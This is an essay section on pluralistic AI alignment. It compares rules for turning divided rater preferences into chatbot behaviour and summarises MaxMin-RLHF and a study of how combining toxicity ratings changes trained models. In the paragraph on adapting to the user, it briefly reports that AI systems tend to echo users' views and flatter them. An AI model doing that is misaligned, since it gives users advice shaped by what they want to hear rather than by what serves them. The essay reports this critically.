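Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer response A, which advises writing back calmly, and 40% prefer response B, which advises not answering. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the second values A at 0 and B at 1. A company could use this vote in at least six ways.

| Rule | What the woman receives |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | A |
| Protect the worst-off group | B, or nearly always B |
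| Sample in proportion | A with a 60% chance, otherwise B |
| Present several answers | Both, with the reasons for each |
| Ask the user | A question, such as how he reacted to earlier replies |
| Adapt to the user | Whichever response the model predicts she will prefer |

Following the majority is easy and treats everyone alike, but it can leave an error in place. If the 40% are right about what such men do, every woman in this situation gets bad advice. If the company tests the chatbot on raters recruited the same way, about 60% of them will approve of A again, so it may not find out.

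In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. They first sort raters into groups by matching each person to the scoring function, out of several, that best predicts their choices. They then refit the functions and repeat the process. Finally, they train the chatbot in steps, each time improving its replies for the group with the lowest average score. In the harassment example, the rule picks B, as before, if the chatbot must always give the same reply. If it could vary its reply, the rule would have it give A about 9% of the time, which would bring both groups to an average of 0.91.

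In one experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the results. On one set of preferences, the MaxMin chatbot's answers beat the original chatbot's 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. Ordinary training scored 55% and 45% when the first group had ten times as many users as the second, and 56% and 52% when the groups were the same size. The equal split is probably the fairer comparison because the MaxMin training also seems to have used an even mix. The test had only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

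Groups sometimes want things that are compatible, such as a film review that is both positive and short. When they want incompatible things, such as for the woman to answer the man or not to answer him, a rule that protects the worst-off group can leave everyone else much worse off. The protected group may also be mistaken. If a few raters firmly believed that a useless remedy cured infections, the rule could move the chatbot's medical advice towards their view. As the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues showed, the rule also requires comparing how much different people value a response, which cannot be inferred from their choices.

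Sampling in proportion gives a minority some influence without letting it decide every case. It suits requests where variety is welcome, such as for a story or a cat's name. But here, it could by chance give two women with the same problem opposite advice. With the made-up values, sampling averages 0.74, compared with 0.94 for always giving B.

Presenting several answers lets the woman see that people disagree and why, but it also gives her more to read while she is frightened and leaves her to choose between them. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest that a balanced presentation may suit views that are equally well justified, while a proportional one may be better when there is a justified consensus, because equal space would exaggerate the support for outliers. Choosing between these presentations requires judging how well justified the views are, which a 60–40 vote does not show.

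If raters disagree because they imagined different situations, the chatbot can resolve the disagreement by asking the user a question. If she says that every earlier reply brought more messages, Paul might well agree with Ines. But asking delays the advice and may give her another question she cannot answer. Asking how the man has behaved, which she knows, is more useful than asking which advice she would like, because that is what she wanted help deciding.

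Adapting to the user works well for tone and length, which are matters of taste, but in advice it can become flattery. Suppose her earlier messages suggest that she likes to smooth things over, so the model predicts that she will prefer A and recommends it. Her preference has no bearing on how the man will react. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research suggesting that AI systems are especially prone to echo users' views on disputed subjects, where users would benefit most from hearing about the dispute. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) calls for training that preserves legitimate diversity while enforcing minimum standards of safety and reliability. Such training would limit the damage, but the raters disagree about whether A is safe at all, so the company would have to settle that question before adapting anything.

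### How much do these choices change a trained model?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* that models that match a population's views, offer several answers or take a chosen perspective remain largely theoretical. They tested a more basic choice: how to combine ratings before training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, and their scores differed in 85% of cases. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small chatbots without safety filters. The table gives the average change in toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same chatbots before this training.

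| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

How the researchers combined the ratings affected the chatbots' toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Chatbots trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's, while using every rating instead of only the most common one changed toxicity by 0.084.

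Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging also removes disagreement, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. The majority vote may have done badly because of ties. With about three raters and a five-point scale, there must often have been no most common rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would make the majority vote similar to picking one rater, and the two results are close. Training only on unanimous ratings also left fewer examples, which could explain some of its poor result.

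The chatbot GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity. Its scores can show that the choice of method changed the trained models considerably, but not which model best represented the raters. A company could reduce toxicity by this measure and still ignore what a minority of its raters cared about.

### The case for one answer

People who still disagree can have good reasons to accept a single rule. The woman needs advice today, and she has a fair claim to the same advice as anyone else in her position. A rule is also open to public scrutiny and challenge because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, written guidelines make the chosen view visible. A charity that helps harassment victims could object to a published rule about answering harassers much more easily than to scores inside a preference model or advice that the chatbot tailors privately to each user.

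Responsibility is also clearer when the company writes the rules. If the chatbot does harm by following one, the company cannot say that it only reflected its raters. Coyne counts this in favour of letting the designers decide, though he also thinks the public should have a binding say in some high-impact decisions.

A written rule can still entrench an error. Röttger and colleagues warn that the people who write it may disregard minority views if marginalised people are not involved. But an error in a written rule is easier to find and correct than one spread across thousands of unexplained labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline each label relies on. The company would then know which labels to review if it changed a guideline.

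In the harassment example, the company could adopt a rule against advising anyone to reply to a person who keeps evading blocks. On the made-up figures, the majority would lose 0.1 each, and the minority would no longer get advice they consider worthless. Ines would agree with the rule, and Paul could apply it without believing it. The company should still keep both original labels and the reasons for them, and find out what happens to women who do and do not write back. If calm replies turned out to stop most such men, Paul's dissent would be a reason to reconsider the rule.
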